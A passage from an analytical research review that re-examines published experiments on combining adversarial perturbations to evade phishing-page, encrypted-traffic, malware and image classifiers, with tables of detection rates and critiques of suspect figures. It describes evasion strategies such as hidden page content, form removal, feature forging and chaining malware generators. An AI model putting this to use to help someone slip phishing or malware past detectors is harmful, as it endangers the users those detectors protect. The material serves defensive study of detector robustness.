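| Detector | Edits | None | First | Second | Both | Additive | Independence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, logistic regression, all features | Address change and link edit, both on the page | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
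| δPhish, random forest, all features | Address change and added links, both on the page | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| δPhish, logistic regression, all features | Address change and added links, both on the page | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Zenodo, neural network, all features | Address features and HTML features, both at the model's input | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
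| δPhish, neural network, HTML features | Added links on the page, form removal in preprocessing | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Zenodo, neural network, HTML features | Added links on the page, footer removal in preprocessing | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

These cases are not typical. The second round alone allows 792 comparisons (66 pairs on each of the 12 detectors that use HTML features), so some small excesses over a prediction would occur by chance. The excess in the first row is too large for that, since the TPR under both edits was 0.32 below even the log-odds prediction, about four times the standard deviation between retrained models. A second version of the attack, for a phisher who knows the extractor's cut-off values, again gave 0.32, from components of 0.80 and 0.93.

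That result comes from the first round of experiments. Yuan and colleagues discuss it as evidence that low-effort attacks can defeat a logistic regression, but they do not mention that each half of the attack was nearly harmless on its own. The result is the clearest case of compounding in their TPR tables, and both edits change the page.

Two mechanisms could produce it: the threshold effect, which requires no interaction in the score, or a link between the two groups of features. Some HTML features depend on the page's address, because the extractor compares the address with the links to decide which of the page's objects are internal. Changing the address can therefore cause internal objects to be counted as external. The published averages cannot distinguish between the two explanations because they don't include scores for individual pages.

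Combining the same two edits gained the attacker nothing on Zenodo's other two detectors with all features. The random forest's TPR was 0.94 both with the edits combined and with the link edit alone. The neural network's TPR was 0.94 with the edits combined, slightly worse for the attacker than the 0.92 with the address change alone.

The last row of the table has a similar limit. Adding links and removing the footer worked well together against the neural network, but the added links raised the outputs of the other two HTML-only models on Zenodo, making pages more likely to be flagged. The logistic regression's output rose from 0.80 with no attack to 0.95 with the added links, and to 0.97 when the footer was also removed. A phisher who could not see the detector's output would not know whether these changes would help evade it.

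The comparisons in the two cross-layer rows come out the same way with higher baselines. Edits that appear to do nothing give the neural network a TPR of 0.81 on δPhish and 0.88 on Zenodo, two points higher than on unaltered pages. Using these figures as the baselines lowers the predictions slightly. As expected, combining the added links with an inert preprocessing edit gives the same TPR as the added links alone.

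### Two results that need caution

Some apparent interactions in the tables are less certain. Removing certain inline markup in preprocessing had no effect alone on Zenodo's HTML-only detectors. When suspicious links were also added to the page, however, it lowered the TPR from 0.48 to 0.40 for the neural network, from 0.64 to 0.58 for the random forest and from 0.72 to 0.62 for the logistic regression. If real, this would be an interaction on every scale.

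But adding long text, which had just as little effect on its own, raised the random forest's TPR under the same link edit from 0.64 to 0.73. Differences of this size may therefore come from how the researchers generated each batch of pages.

A much larger drop is probably a mistake in the table. Removing the footer lowered the TPR of Zenodo's HTML-only random forest from 0.90 to 0.86, and changing only the type of the password field left it at 0.90. The listed TPR for the two edits together is 0.15. If correct, this would be a very large interaction, and Yuan and colleagues cite the pair as an example of an effective attack. But the figures for all three HTML-only detectors, including the standard deviations, are identical to those in the next column, for footer removal with hidden content, so one column may have overwritten the other. The password-field edit also had no effect when the researchers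 paired it with other preprocessing edits.

### The competition detectors

Results for the competition detectors are average confidence scores over ten pages, although the notes under the tables label them TPRs. The prediction formulas apply to shares of pages, so using them on average scores is an analogy. A fall in the average also does not show how many verdicts changed.

Yuan and colleagues single out a pair of perturbations that combines hidden content on the page with form removal. They class form removal as a preprocessing-space edit. The pair lowered the average score of all eight detectors, a reduction they call "both shocking and expected" because the attack works in both the problem space and the feature space.

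On m1, the average score was 0.87 with no attack, 0.67 with form removal, 0.52 with hidden content and 0.41 with both. If the two effects were independent, the combined score would be 0.40. On m3, the corresponding scores were 0.88, 0.66, 0.51 and 0.38, and the combined score under independence would be 0.38. On both detectors, the combination clearly lowered the score more than either perturbation alone, but not more than expected under independence, so the effects did not compound by that standard. The combined scores were also higher than the 0.32 on m1 and 0.29 on m3 expected if the two reductions added.

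The close match to independence is weak evidence that the two perturbations act independently. The standard deviations were 0.18 on m1 and 0.20 on m3 for the pair, and above 0.26 for form removal alone. With that much variation and only ten pages, the data could not distinguish independence from a modest interaction in either direction.

On the other six detectors, one edit did nearly all the work:

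- On m0 and m2, hidden content alone took the score from about 0.9 to 0.02, and the pair took it to 0.01.
- On m4 to m7, hidden content had no useful effect. Form removal alone gave scores of 0.57, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.64, and the pair gave 0.57, 0.65, 0.57 and 0.66.

Combining the two edits lowered every detector's score, but the drop was appreciably larger than with the stronger edit alone only on m1 and m3. An average over all eight detectors would hide this difference.

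The result also doesn't show what happens when an attacker works at two layers. The competition detectors accepted only HTML, and the researchers had no way to write to the detectors' preprocessing, so "different spaces" can only have meant different edits to the submitted HTML. Removing the forms from a real phishing page would also usually stop it from collecting passwords, so an ordinary phisher could not just use this pair. An intruder inside the detector could hide the forms from the extractor while leaving the page intact, but the experiment did not test that.

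### Checking the single-edit scores

The comparison on m1 and m3 also depends on the scores for the single edits, and some of these are suspect. In the table for the competition detectors, all six ML-space edits have identical averages and standard deviations on every detector. On m1 to m7, three different preprocessing edits share one set of values, and deleting all of a page's text and adding long text share another set. Different edits are unlikely to produce the same scores on all seven detectors.

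The results for pairs of edits provide a check on the figures for form removal alone, because adding an edit that does nothing should not change the result. Form removal paired with an inert rewriting of links gives 0.67 on m1 and 0.66 on m3, the same values listed for form removal alone. This gives some independent support to the figures used in the two comparisons above. The check fails on m0, where the table lists 0.91 for form removal alone but pairs with inert edits give about 0.61.

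The table lists a score of 0.67 on m1 for removing inline markup, yet pairing this edit with nearly inert edits gives about 0.82. If the edits act independently, combining this one with hidden content should give 0.40 if the listed score is right, or 0.49 if the true score is 0.82. The observed score was 0.52, so the edits appear to interfere with each other under the first figure but are close to independent under the second. A wrong baseline can therefore make edits appear to interact even when every score for the combined attack is correct.

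### A pair of page edits that did compound

The best evidence of compounding on the competition detectors comes from two edits at the same layer, one to how the page sets up its input fields and one to its whitespace. The table gives average confidence scores.

| Detector | None | Input fields | Whitespace | Both | Additive | Independence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
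| m1 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| m2 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| m3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| m4 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| m5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| m6 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| m7 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Applying both edits lowered the score more than the stronger edit alone on all eight detectors. The drop exceeded the additive prediction on six detectors, and it exceeded all three predictions on m1, m5 and m7. On m5, the input-field edit lowered the score by 0.02 when used alone, but by 0.12 when added to the whitespace edit.

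The standard deviations for the pair range from 0.12 to 0.23, so the excess on any one detector could be chance. The consistency across detectors is stronger evidence, but weaker than eight separate experiments would provide, because the researchers used the same ten pages each time. Several of the detectors also respond so similarly to other edits that they may be closely related.

On the researchers' own detectors, the two edits had almost no effect. Alone or together, they changed the TPR of each HTML-only model by no more than about two points on either collection. The edits may have changed properties of the page that the 22 HTML features do not measure.

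In another pair, the whitespace edit sometimes strengthened the second edit and sometimes lost some or all of its own effect. When the researchers combined it with an edit that disguises the page's body, the score on m5 fell to 0.15, compared with 0.43 for the disguise alone and 0.67 for the whitespace edit alone. All three predictions were higher, at above 0.25. The same happened on m1, but less strongly. On m6, however, the whitespace edit gave 0.73 alone and 0.85 with the disguise, slightly above the score for the unaltered pages. The pair was also weaker than the whitespace edit alone on m2, m3 and m7.

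### Pairs that did less than one of their parts

The results for the three pairs that combined preprocessing-space and ML-space edits were puzzling in the opposite way. On Zenodo, the ML-space edit named in the table (deleting the page's body) by itself cut the TPR of the HTML-only models to 0.43 for the neural network, 0.46 for the random forest and 0.32 for the logistic regression. Removing the footer in preprocessing had a much smaller effect, with TPRs of 0.64, 0.86 and 0.76.

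The two together gave 0.64, 0.86 and 0.76, exactly the same as footer removal alone, including the standard deviations. The other two pairs, in which the preprocessing edit did nothing, did not change the TPR from its no-attack value.

If both edits had worked, the combined results should show some effect of the stronger one. More plausibly, the second edit either did not take effect in the combined runs or was a different edit. The article supports the latter possibility, because in the text Yuan and colleagues describe the ML-space edit as breaking the page's tags, not deleting its body. Breaking the tags alone had no effect on these detectors, so the combined results would be unsurprising if that was the edit used. The competition detectors show the same pattern. On m6, the table lists a score of 0.07 for body deletion alone, but 0.72 to 0.79 for the three pairs.

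The researchers conclude from these pairs that attacks that take a lot of effort are not always effective. That may be true, but these results barely test it, because either one edit failed to reach the model or the researchers chose an ML-space edit that was harmless from the start.

A different pair did change the result, in the defender's favour. On δPhish, removing forms and removing the footer each lowered the TPR of the HTML-only neural network slightly, from 0.79 to about 0.75. Removing both raised it to 1.00, as it did for the other two HTML-only models. Deleting the HTML entirely gave the same figures, so the two removals together may have damaged the page so badly that the extractor had nothing left to work with. This explanation remains a guess, because the same pair did not have the effect of an empty page on Zenodo, where empty pages tend to pass as benign.

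One description in the first round has a similar problem. Besides the page edits in the first table, the researchers tested an attack that changed address and HTML features together in preprocessing. On Zenodo, the logistic regression with all features fell to 0.06 under this attack, compared with 0.46 and 0.91 under the separate attacks. That would be another large interaction. But according to the article, the combined attack sets exactly the same features to the same values as the address attack alone, so the two should have given identical results. Either the description or the experiment is wrong, and the 0.06 cannot count as evidence until someone establishes which.

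### How the researchers read the results, and what followed

Because multi-space attacks exploit weaknesses at different stages of detection, Yuan and colleagues expected them to evade detectors better than the corresponding single-space attacks. They conclude that combining preprocessing and page edits has "greater destructive power" than other mixtures because it crosses between feature space and problem space. They are more cautious about pairs of page edits, which they say can evade detectors but with effects that vary by detector. They call the wider evaluation a proof of concept and do not claim that every detector would respond the same way.

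The tables support the caution better than they support the explanation. Most of the effect of the most destructive cross-layer pairs came from hidden content on the page. The largest gain over the separate edits came from combining an address change with a link edit, both at the page layer. Some cross-layer pairs did beat every prediction, such as added links and form removal on δPhish, but the results don't isolate the crossing of layers as the cause. A fair test would compare same-layer pairs with cross-layer pairs while holding the strength of the separate edits constant, and the researchers did not choose their pairs that way.

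The doctoral thesis of the first author, Yuan, *Machine Learning for Phishing Website Detection*, reprints the stacked-attack experiments but does not replicate them. It contains the same mismatch between text and table over the ML-space edit, so it does not show which edit the researchers applied.

The thesis also examines whether altered pages still deceive people, as does *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024). In a user study with 7,050 responses, Yuan found that participants were more likely to notice adversarial phishing pages that contained typing errors. The stacking experiments did not test whether pages still deceived people. A page counted as a success for the attacker once the detector missed it, even if the edits would make a visitor suspicious.

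## Do network-traffic and malware detectors show the same pattern?

On phishing pages, a second edit usually added little. Four of the six clearest exceptions involved detectors that read both a page's address and its HTML, so editing one left the other as evidence. Experiments on network traffic and malware test this explanation more directly, and also show that a second change can undo the effect of the first.

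### Forging one view of encrypted traffic, then both

Malware usually contacts its operator for instructions over a command-and-control (C2) channel. Most of these channels now use TLS, the protocol that also encrypts ordinary web traffic. A detector cannot read the encrypted messages, so it must judge them by size, timing and other outward signs. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) tested such detectors on 17,577 TLS flows from 62 recordings of real infections with Cobalt Strike, an attack tool. They labelled flows malicious if they went to published C2 addresses, which 55.1 per cent did.

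The detectors used two sets of features, or views. The flow view has 67 features that describe how a connection behaves, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. Nine of them measure how often and how regularly one machine contacts another, since malware tends to contact its operator at set intervals. The handshake view has 16 features from the unencrypted opening of a TLS connection, including the server's name, the certificate's validity period and fingerprints of the options that each side offered. A third configuration, the fused model, used both views and had 82 features, because the views share one.

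Nguyen-Huu and colleagues measured detection with F1, which combines the TPR with precision, the share of flagged flows that are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

On unaltered traffic, a random forest scored 0.856 with the flow view, 0.762 with the handshake view and 0.859 with both. The best fusion method scored 0.878. Labeling every flow malicious scored 0.711, because more than half of the test flows were malicious.

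To simulate an attack, the researchers replaced the features in one view of each malicious flow with values from a random benign flow, without retraining the detectors. They left durations and TCP flag counts unchanged because an attacker could change these only by interfering with how the machine manages its connections. They changed no packets, so these were model-input perturbations.

Forging the flow features cut the flow view's F1 from 0.856 to 0.077 but didn't affect the handshake view, which doesn't use those features. Forging the handshake features lowered the handshake view's F1 and left the flow view unaffected. The fused model kept some of its detection ability under either attack alone, but forging both views reduced F1 to about 0.07 in all three configurations. The benign flows stayed the same, so the number of false alarms should have too. In that case, an F1 of 0.077 corresponds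 to a TPR of roughly 5 per cent.

Against the two single-view detectors, adding a second perturbation had no further effect once the first had worked. The attacker had a reason to combine them only against the fused model. It is less clear how strongly the two perturbations compounded, because Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe the fused model's result under one forged view only in words, without giving an F1 score. On an additive scale, the fused model's F1 would have to average above about 0.46 across the two single-view attacks for the combined result to count as compounding. The only effect size they report for the attack is a difference of 0.590, and they don't say which two conditions it compares.

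### Fallback evidence

If an attacker forges only one view of a flow, a fused model can still flag the flow because the other view looks malicious. Perturbing the second view removes the remaining evidence. This resembles the earlier case of a page that must get past two checks, except that a fused model combines both views into a single score.

The two views were almost redundant on unaltered traffic. The two strongest models nearly always made their errors on the same flows, so fusing the views improved F1 by at most 0.022. This redundancy allows one view to replace the other during an attack, but an evaluator who tested only unaltered traffic might discard the second view as useless.

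Malware detection offers a clearer measurement. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) trained three models on different properties of Windows programs: the distribution of their bytes, their content (such as text strings and library names) and their structure. The models detected 94, 89 and 93 per cent of ordinary malware, respectively. They then added material from benign programs to malicious ones. The byte model flagged only 25.0 per cent of the altered files and the content model 18.4 per cent, but the structural model flagged 94.2 per cent. A filter that rejected any file flagged by at least one model caught 95.6 per cent.

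The changes therefore hid most of the files from two views but left the third intact. An attacker who hid the files better from the first two would have gained almost nothing, because the structural model alone did nearly as well as the full filter. However, the filter also rejected 15.5 per cent of legitimate training data.

Fallback evidence would also explain much of the phishing study's results, but a second edit does not always help when a detector has a second source of evidence. Combining the address and link edits had a strong compounding effect against one detector but gained nothing against two others that used the same features.

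The collapse in the traffic study was almost inevitable. If an attacker copied every feature of a benign flow, the detector would have to give both flows the same verdict, so its TPR would fall to its FPR however well it worked. Forging both views replaced 54 of the 82 features, including most of those that separate malicious traffic from benign. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues call the result an upper bound on the attacker's power, because it assumes perfect imitation and may combine values that no real connection could have.

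The bound is less reliable for attacks on a single view. The researchers drew the forged values at random, but an attacker who knew the model could choose the values that the model would score as most benign. In a fused model, these might outweigh the suspicious evidence in the other view, so the attacker would not need to perturb that view as well. The fused model's partial resistance therefore applies to random imitation and may not extend to a targeted attack.

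### When one change must pass two checks

A separate component can also provide fallback evidence. Malware changes over time, so some defenders run a drift detector alongside their classifier. The detector sends the files least like the training data to a human analyst. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks that have to get past both. In most of its experiments, the analyst could inspect the 500 most unusual files from a month's collection. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the file benign and the file was not unusual enough for inspection.

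The attacker in this study knew a tenth of the training data, built substitute models from it and searched for one perturbation to apply to every malicious file. The table gives the attack's success rate against the classifier alone, using perturbations generated on a substitute classifier. The perturbation limit restricts how much any scaled feature can change for Windows, and how many features can change for Android.

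| Windows limit | Success | Android limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.7% | 50 | 72.1% |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 100 | 74.3% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 200 | 98.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 500 | 98.9% |

Larger perturbations were at least as effective against the classifier as smaller ones. But with a drift detector called CADE in place, overall success began to fall once perturbations passed a certain size. CADE uses a neural network to turn each file into a point, then measures how far that point lies from the centres of the benign and malicious groups. Very large feature values were unlike anything in the training data, so they pushed the file away from the benign centre and made it more likely to reach an analyst, even though they also made the classifier more confident.

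On Android, raising the limit from 50 to 100 changed features slightly increased success against the classifier but reduced overall success. Overall success recovered when the limit rose to 200 and the attacker could choose from 1,000 candidate features instead of 200. Yang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider choice, which included features that moved files towards the benign class without making them look as unusual.

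A second drift detector, Transcendent, did not create the same conflict. It builds a boundary between the benign and malicious groups and treats files close to that boundary as unusual. A heavily altered file can lie far from the benign centre but also far from the boundary on the benign side. CADE would flag this file but Transcendent might not, so large perturbations aimed at the classifier worked better against Transcendent.

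Yang and colleagues generated each perturbation against either a substitute classifier or a substitute for the drift detector's network, and did not combine the two. Their results show that a change that helps evade one check can make it harder to evade another. Stacking a separate change for each check might avoid this conflict or make it worse.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tried to pursue both aims in one search. Their attacker has full access to a malware classifier and can directly change the feature vectors it receives. The search rewards a benign verdict and penalizes changes that make the file less like the original malware. They tested three penalties and measured drift with the population stability index (PSI), which rises as the distribution of the classifier's scores shifts. The table shows results for a maximum change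 of 0.1 per feature.

| Penalty | Classified as benign | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| Change in the features' relative proportions (KL) | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Distance from the original file (ℓ2) | 3.1% | 0.076 |
| Difference between whole batches of files (MMD) | 58.5% | 0.299 |

Every penalty reduced both drift and attack success, but the batch penalty allowed more success with less drift than the proportions penalty. With a limit of 0.2, the batch-penalized attack reached 94.9 per cent success at a PSI of 0.333, which was higher success and lower PSI than the unpenalized attack achieved with a limit of 0.1. Acharya and Zhang nevertheless conclude that the batch penalty makes attacks more detectable, a conclusion that reflects their tests with very small changes.

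The attacks caused little evasion in those small-change tests. The researchers count every malicious file that the classifier labels benign after the attack, including any it had already missed. In one test, 3.08 per cent of files passed as benign, while the largest gap between the distributions of scores before and after the attack was only 0.0038. The share of files below the decision threshold can't have changed by more than that gap, which is 0.38 percentage points. If both figures come from the same files, the classifier must have missed at least about 2.7 per cent of the malware before the attack.

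The same calculation limits what any penalty can achieve against this type of monitor. Acharya and Zhang compare the classifier's scores for the same malware before and after the attack, so an attack that hides most of the malware must produce a large gap. CADE measures where a file lies relative to the training data, which has no built-in link to whether the attack succeeds. The conflict that Yang and colleagues found is therefore stronger evidence than Acharya and Zhang's result that fooling one component can make another harder to fool.

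Defenders can also put a fixed limit on a component that can make mistakes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a pipeline in which rules restrict which alerts a language model may dismiss.

### Combining malware generators

The most direct tests of stacked changes to real programs come from studies of malware generators, which alter malicious files while trying to keep them working. In *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, Kozák and Jureček (2023) applied all 25 ordered pairs of five generators, including each generator paired with itself, to 2,000 malicious Windows files and submitted the modified files to nine antivirus products. The generators had optimized their changes against public classifiers, not against these products.

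In each pair, the first generator altered every file, and the second altered only the files that the antivirus product still detected. A pair therefore could not do worse than its first generator alone, but it could do worse than the second alone, because the second generator received files that the first had already changed.

The best pair was AMG-random, which applies changes chosen at random, followed by MAB-Malware, which learns which changes tend to work. The pair evaded detection on 15.9 per cent of files on average, compared with 11.7 per cent for AMG-random alone, the best single generator. That is a gain of 4.2 percentage points, or 36 per cent in relative terms. Against the weakest antivirus product, the rate rose from 34.5 to 44.8 per cent.

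Kozák and Jureček also report some much larger gains, but these are measured against a weaker baseline. The largest is an 8,650 per cent increase against one product, when AMG-random followed a generator that had evaded that product on 0.11 per cent of files. These figures imply that the pair's evasion rate was between 9 and 10 per cent. AMG-random alone achieved 11.9 per cent against the same product, so the attacker would have done better without the first generator.

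*A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) uses the same procedure with three generators and subtracts the better single rate from the combined one. The next table shows four of the antivirus results alongside a test by Dolejš and colleagues. All figures are attack success rates in per cent, so a rate above the prediction is evidence of compounding. The predictions use the published single rates, which in the first four rows are averages over the nine products.

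| Changes | Stronger alone | Weaker alone | Both | Independence | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMG-random, then MAB-Malware | 11.7 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| Gym-malware, then GAMMA section injection | 44.1 | 10.9 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 55.0 |
| GAMMA section injection, then Full DOS | 10.9 | 1.3 | 15.1 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Full DOS, then Gym-malware | 44.1 | 1.3 | 38.7 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Added sections and added import entries | 39.0 | 2.9 | 34.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 |

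The first row is the best evidence of compounding. An attacker who ran the two generators separately and kept whichever version evaded could succeed on at most 13.9 per cent of files, and would reach that figure only if no file evaded under both. Applying both generators to the same file did better, which suggests that some files needed both sets of changes. But chance could also explain the result, because AMG-random picks its changes at random and a different run might have evaded on different files. Broken files are another possible explanation, because Kozák and Jureček didn't check whether the altered files still ran, and a broken program may look less malicious.

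The second pair beat its stronger generator by five points, about what two independent attacks would achieve. The third pair beat both predictions, although Full DOS, which alters an obsolete part of the file header, had almost no effect alone. Running GAMMA section injection twice raised the rate by 3.1 points, so most of the third pair's 4.1-point gain could come from a second attempt of any kind rather than from an interaction between the two attacks.

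Using the same generator twice also produced the highest evasion rate in the comparison. Gym-malware, which learns sequences of changes by trial and error, evaded detection on 44.1 per cent of files when used once and 58.3 per cent when used twice, while no pair of different generators exceeded 49.2 per cent. A mixed pair that beats the best single generator therefore doesn't show that different changes reinforce each other, because repeating one generator may work even better. In the earlier study by Kozák and Jureček, repeating a generator gave only marginal improvements, so the benefit of repetition depends on the generator.

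In the last two rows, the combined attack did worse than the stronger of its parts alone. Full DOS evidently changed many files in a way that made Gym-malware less effective. Dolejš and colleagues tested their changes against the attacker's own substitute classifier. Adding two sections of benign material let 39.0 per cent of the previously detected files evade it. Adding two import entries, which list outside functions that a program can use, let 2.9 per cent evade it, and making both changes let 34.5 per cent evade it.

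The import entries may have made the files more suspicious, but the combined attack may also have inserted less benign material. Files grew by 392 kilobytes on average when only sections were added, and by 312 when both sections and import entries were added. Increasing the additions to eight of each type raised success to 50.8 per cent and file growth to 758 kilobytes. Dolejš and colleagues did not test eight sections alone, so the improvement could come entirely from the larger amount of added material.

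More recent generators search over many changes at once instead of running two existing tools in sequence. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Hrdonka and Jureček, 2026) describes one that tries 12 types of change, keeps the most promising versions and alters them again. It evaded a neural network on 67.7 per cent of the Linux malware that the network had originally detected, and reduced the average malware score by 0.50. The most successful changes used text typical of benign programs, and the network seemed sensitive to this text wherever it appeared in the file. Changes that look different to a programmer may therefore have the same effect on the network as making one perturbation larger.

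*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) relays a bigger claim for MalwareTotal, a generator that learns which of many changes to apply. MalwareTotal's developers report an evasion rate of 98.7 per cent against a standard classifier, compared with 76.5 per cent for MAB-Malware and 74.3 per cent for GAMMA section injection. The systems also differ in how they search, so the 22-point gap between MalwareTotal and MAB-Malware does not isolate the effect of combining changes.

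### From altered features back to packets

The generators produce actual files, but the traffic and drift experiments changed feature vectors. In network intrusion detection, a program called a flow exporter computes these features from packets, and many of them depend on each other. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) examined whether successful feature-level attacks respect these dependencies. They changed timing features, volume features or both in 4,788 denial-of-service records that a neural network had detected.

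They compared FGSM and PGD, two standard attacks that use the model's gradient, and checked the altered vectors for contradictions. For example, two fields that count the same bytes should agree, and the mean packet length should lie between the shortest and the longest. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, includes only evasions that introduced no contradiction.

| Features changed | Attack | Evaded | Evaded without a contradiction |
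|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 0.1% |

Even without the checks, changing both volume and timing features did no better than changing volume alone. This result reflects the search more than the features, because an attack that may change both groups can always leave the timing alone. Espindola and colleagues ran PGD from only one starting point per record.

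Applying the checks reverses the ranking. Timing changes alone produced the most evasions that could plausibly correspond to real traffic, and adding volume changes eliminated almost all of them. However, the attacks were not constrained to keep the features consistent, and an attack with that constraint might find more valid combinations. The checks cover only a few of the links between features, so passing them doesn't prove that an attacker could produce the vector.

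Espindola and colleagues also examined traffic in which the packets themselves had altered timing, lengths or both. After the flow exporter recomputed the features, every record passed the checks. But they did not measure how many of these records evaded the detector, so their study shows only that packet changes produce consistent features.

Measurement is difficult partly because altered timing can change how the exporter groups packets into flows, leaving no reliable way to match each new record with its original. This regrouping can also make an attack fail. In the command-and-control study, the exporter ended a flow after 120 seconds of inactivity. An attacker who lengthened a pause beyond that limit to imitate slower benign traffic would split one flow into two, and every total and average would then be calculated from a different set of packets.

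## Does the order of perturbations matter, and does optimising them together help?

A later pipeline step can change the effect of an earlier perturbation, as a flow exporter does when it regroups altered packets. One perturbation can also change the effect of another, so their combined effect may depend on their order. Researchers have studied this most formally in image classification, where they can apply changes in any order and use the model's gradient to tune each one. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2023, and most of the models identify the object in a photograph rather than detect attacks. The perturbations also usually enter at one layer, the image itself. These studies report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack, instead of the TPR.

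### Why order matters

Two operations commute if swapping them leaves the result unchanged. Most pairs of image edits do not commute. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attacker adds 0.2 to the brightness and multiplies by 0.7 to reduce the contrast. Any value above 1 becomes 1, which is called clipping. Two neighbouring pixels start at 0.85 and 0.95:

| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
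|---|---|---|
| Brightness, then contrast | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| Contrast, then brightness | 0.595 and 0.665 | 0.795 and 0.865 |

In the first order, clipping makes the two pixels identical, and no later step can restore the difference. If that difference was an adversarial perturbation, the brightness step has erased it. Erasure could also explain the phishing pairs in which one edit seemed to vanish, although a mislabelled edit is a more likely explanation.

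Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, measured order effects on ImageNet photographs. They paired noise, which could change each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range, with one of five changes that a camera or editing program might make. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, against a network trained to resist noise. Noise alone succeeded on 46.3 per cent of the images that the network had classified correctly. The independence prediction is calculated from the success rates of the individual perturbations.

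| Other change | Alone | Before the noise | After the noise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 39.9 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| Saturation | 6.7 | 52.4 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| Rotation | 19.9 | 60.6 | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Brightness | 14.6 | 56.5 | 50.9 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 10.8 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 52.1 |

All five pairs did better when the noise came last, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The order also determines whether a pair seems to compound, because every pair exceeds the independence prediction with the noise last and falls short of it with the noise first. Only contrast followed by noise also exceeds the additive prediction, by about one point.

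The order probably matters because the attack fits its noise to the exact image it is given. If the attacker then rotates the image, the noise no longer lines up with the model's input. Reducing the contrast by 30 per cent also shrinks any noise already present by 30 per cent. The paired attacks may have had more attempts per image than the noise attack alone, which would exaggerate the excess over independence. But extra attempts would help both orders, so they do not explain the gap between them.

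### Searching for the strengths and the order

Six perturbations can be applied in 720 different orders. Hsiung and colleagues built a composite attack that searches for a good order as well as a good strength for each perturbation. It works in rounds:

1. The attack picks a starting order and a random strength for each component within set limits, such as a rotation of up to 10 degrees either way.
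2. It applies the first component and adjusts its strength in ten small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. It then fixes that strength and passes the altered image to the next component.
3. It stops as soon as the model gives a wrong label.
4. If the model is still right after the last component, the attack revises the order and begins another round, up to a maximum of five.

The adjustment in the second step is

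δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ)),

where δ is the component's strength, α is the step size and L is the classification loss. Clipping here keeps the strength within its limits.

An order has no gradient because a component can't move by a fraction of a place. Hsiung and colleagues therefore use a table of weights, with a row for each position and a column for each component, where every row and column adds up to one. The attack creates a blended image by applying every component at every position in proportion to its weight. It then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts the weights to increase the loss, and converts the table back into a single order. For example, if rotation has a weight of 0.7 in first place and noise has 0.3, rotation goes first.

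Learning the order made the attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network had a robust accuracy of 10.8 per cent when all six components were applied in random order, and 3.7 per cent when the attack learned the order. With only the five components other than noise, the figures were 31.5 and 21.3 per cent. Learning the order raised attack success by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. The random version reshuffled the components between rounds, so the comparison did not depend on a single unlucky order.

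Optimising all the strengths at once, instead of one after another, did not help. Against the noise-trained network, the success rate of the full attack with a learned order fell from 95.8 to 72.0 per cent. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the larger number of variables made the search harder.

That explanation fits the results for a network with standard training. Noise alone fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly, but the simultaneous attack, which included noise, succeeded on only 91.5 per cent. A perfect search would have matched the noise attack by setting the other components to have no effect. The experiment therefore shows that the search method was weak, not that joint optimisation is inferior in principle. The one-at-a-time search is also limited, because it chooses each strength for its immediate effect and cannot choose a less effective early step that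 would make a later one more effective.

Neither method suits an ordinary phisher, because both need the model's gradient and many edits to a page or program have no adjustable strength. An attacker could still try several orders if they can see the verdict, but otherwise would have to choose one in advance.

### From one perturbation to six

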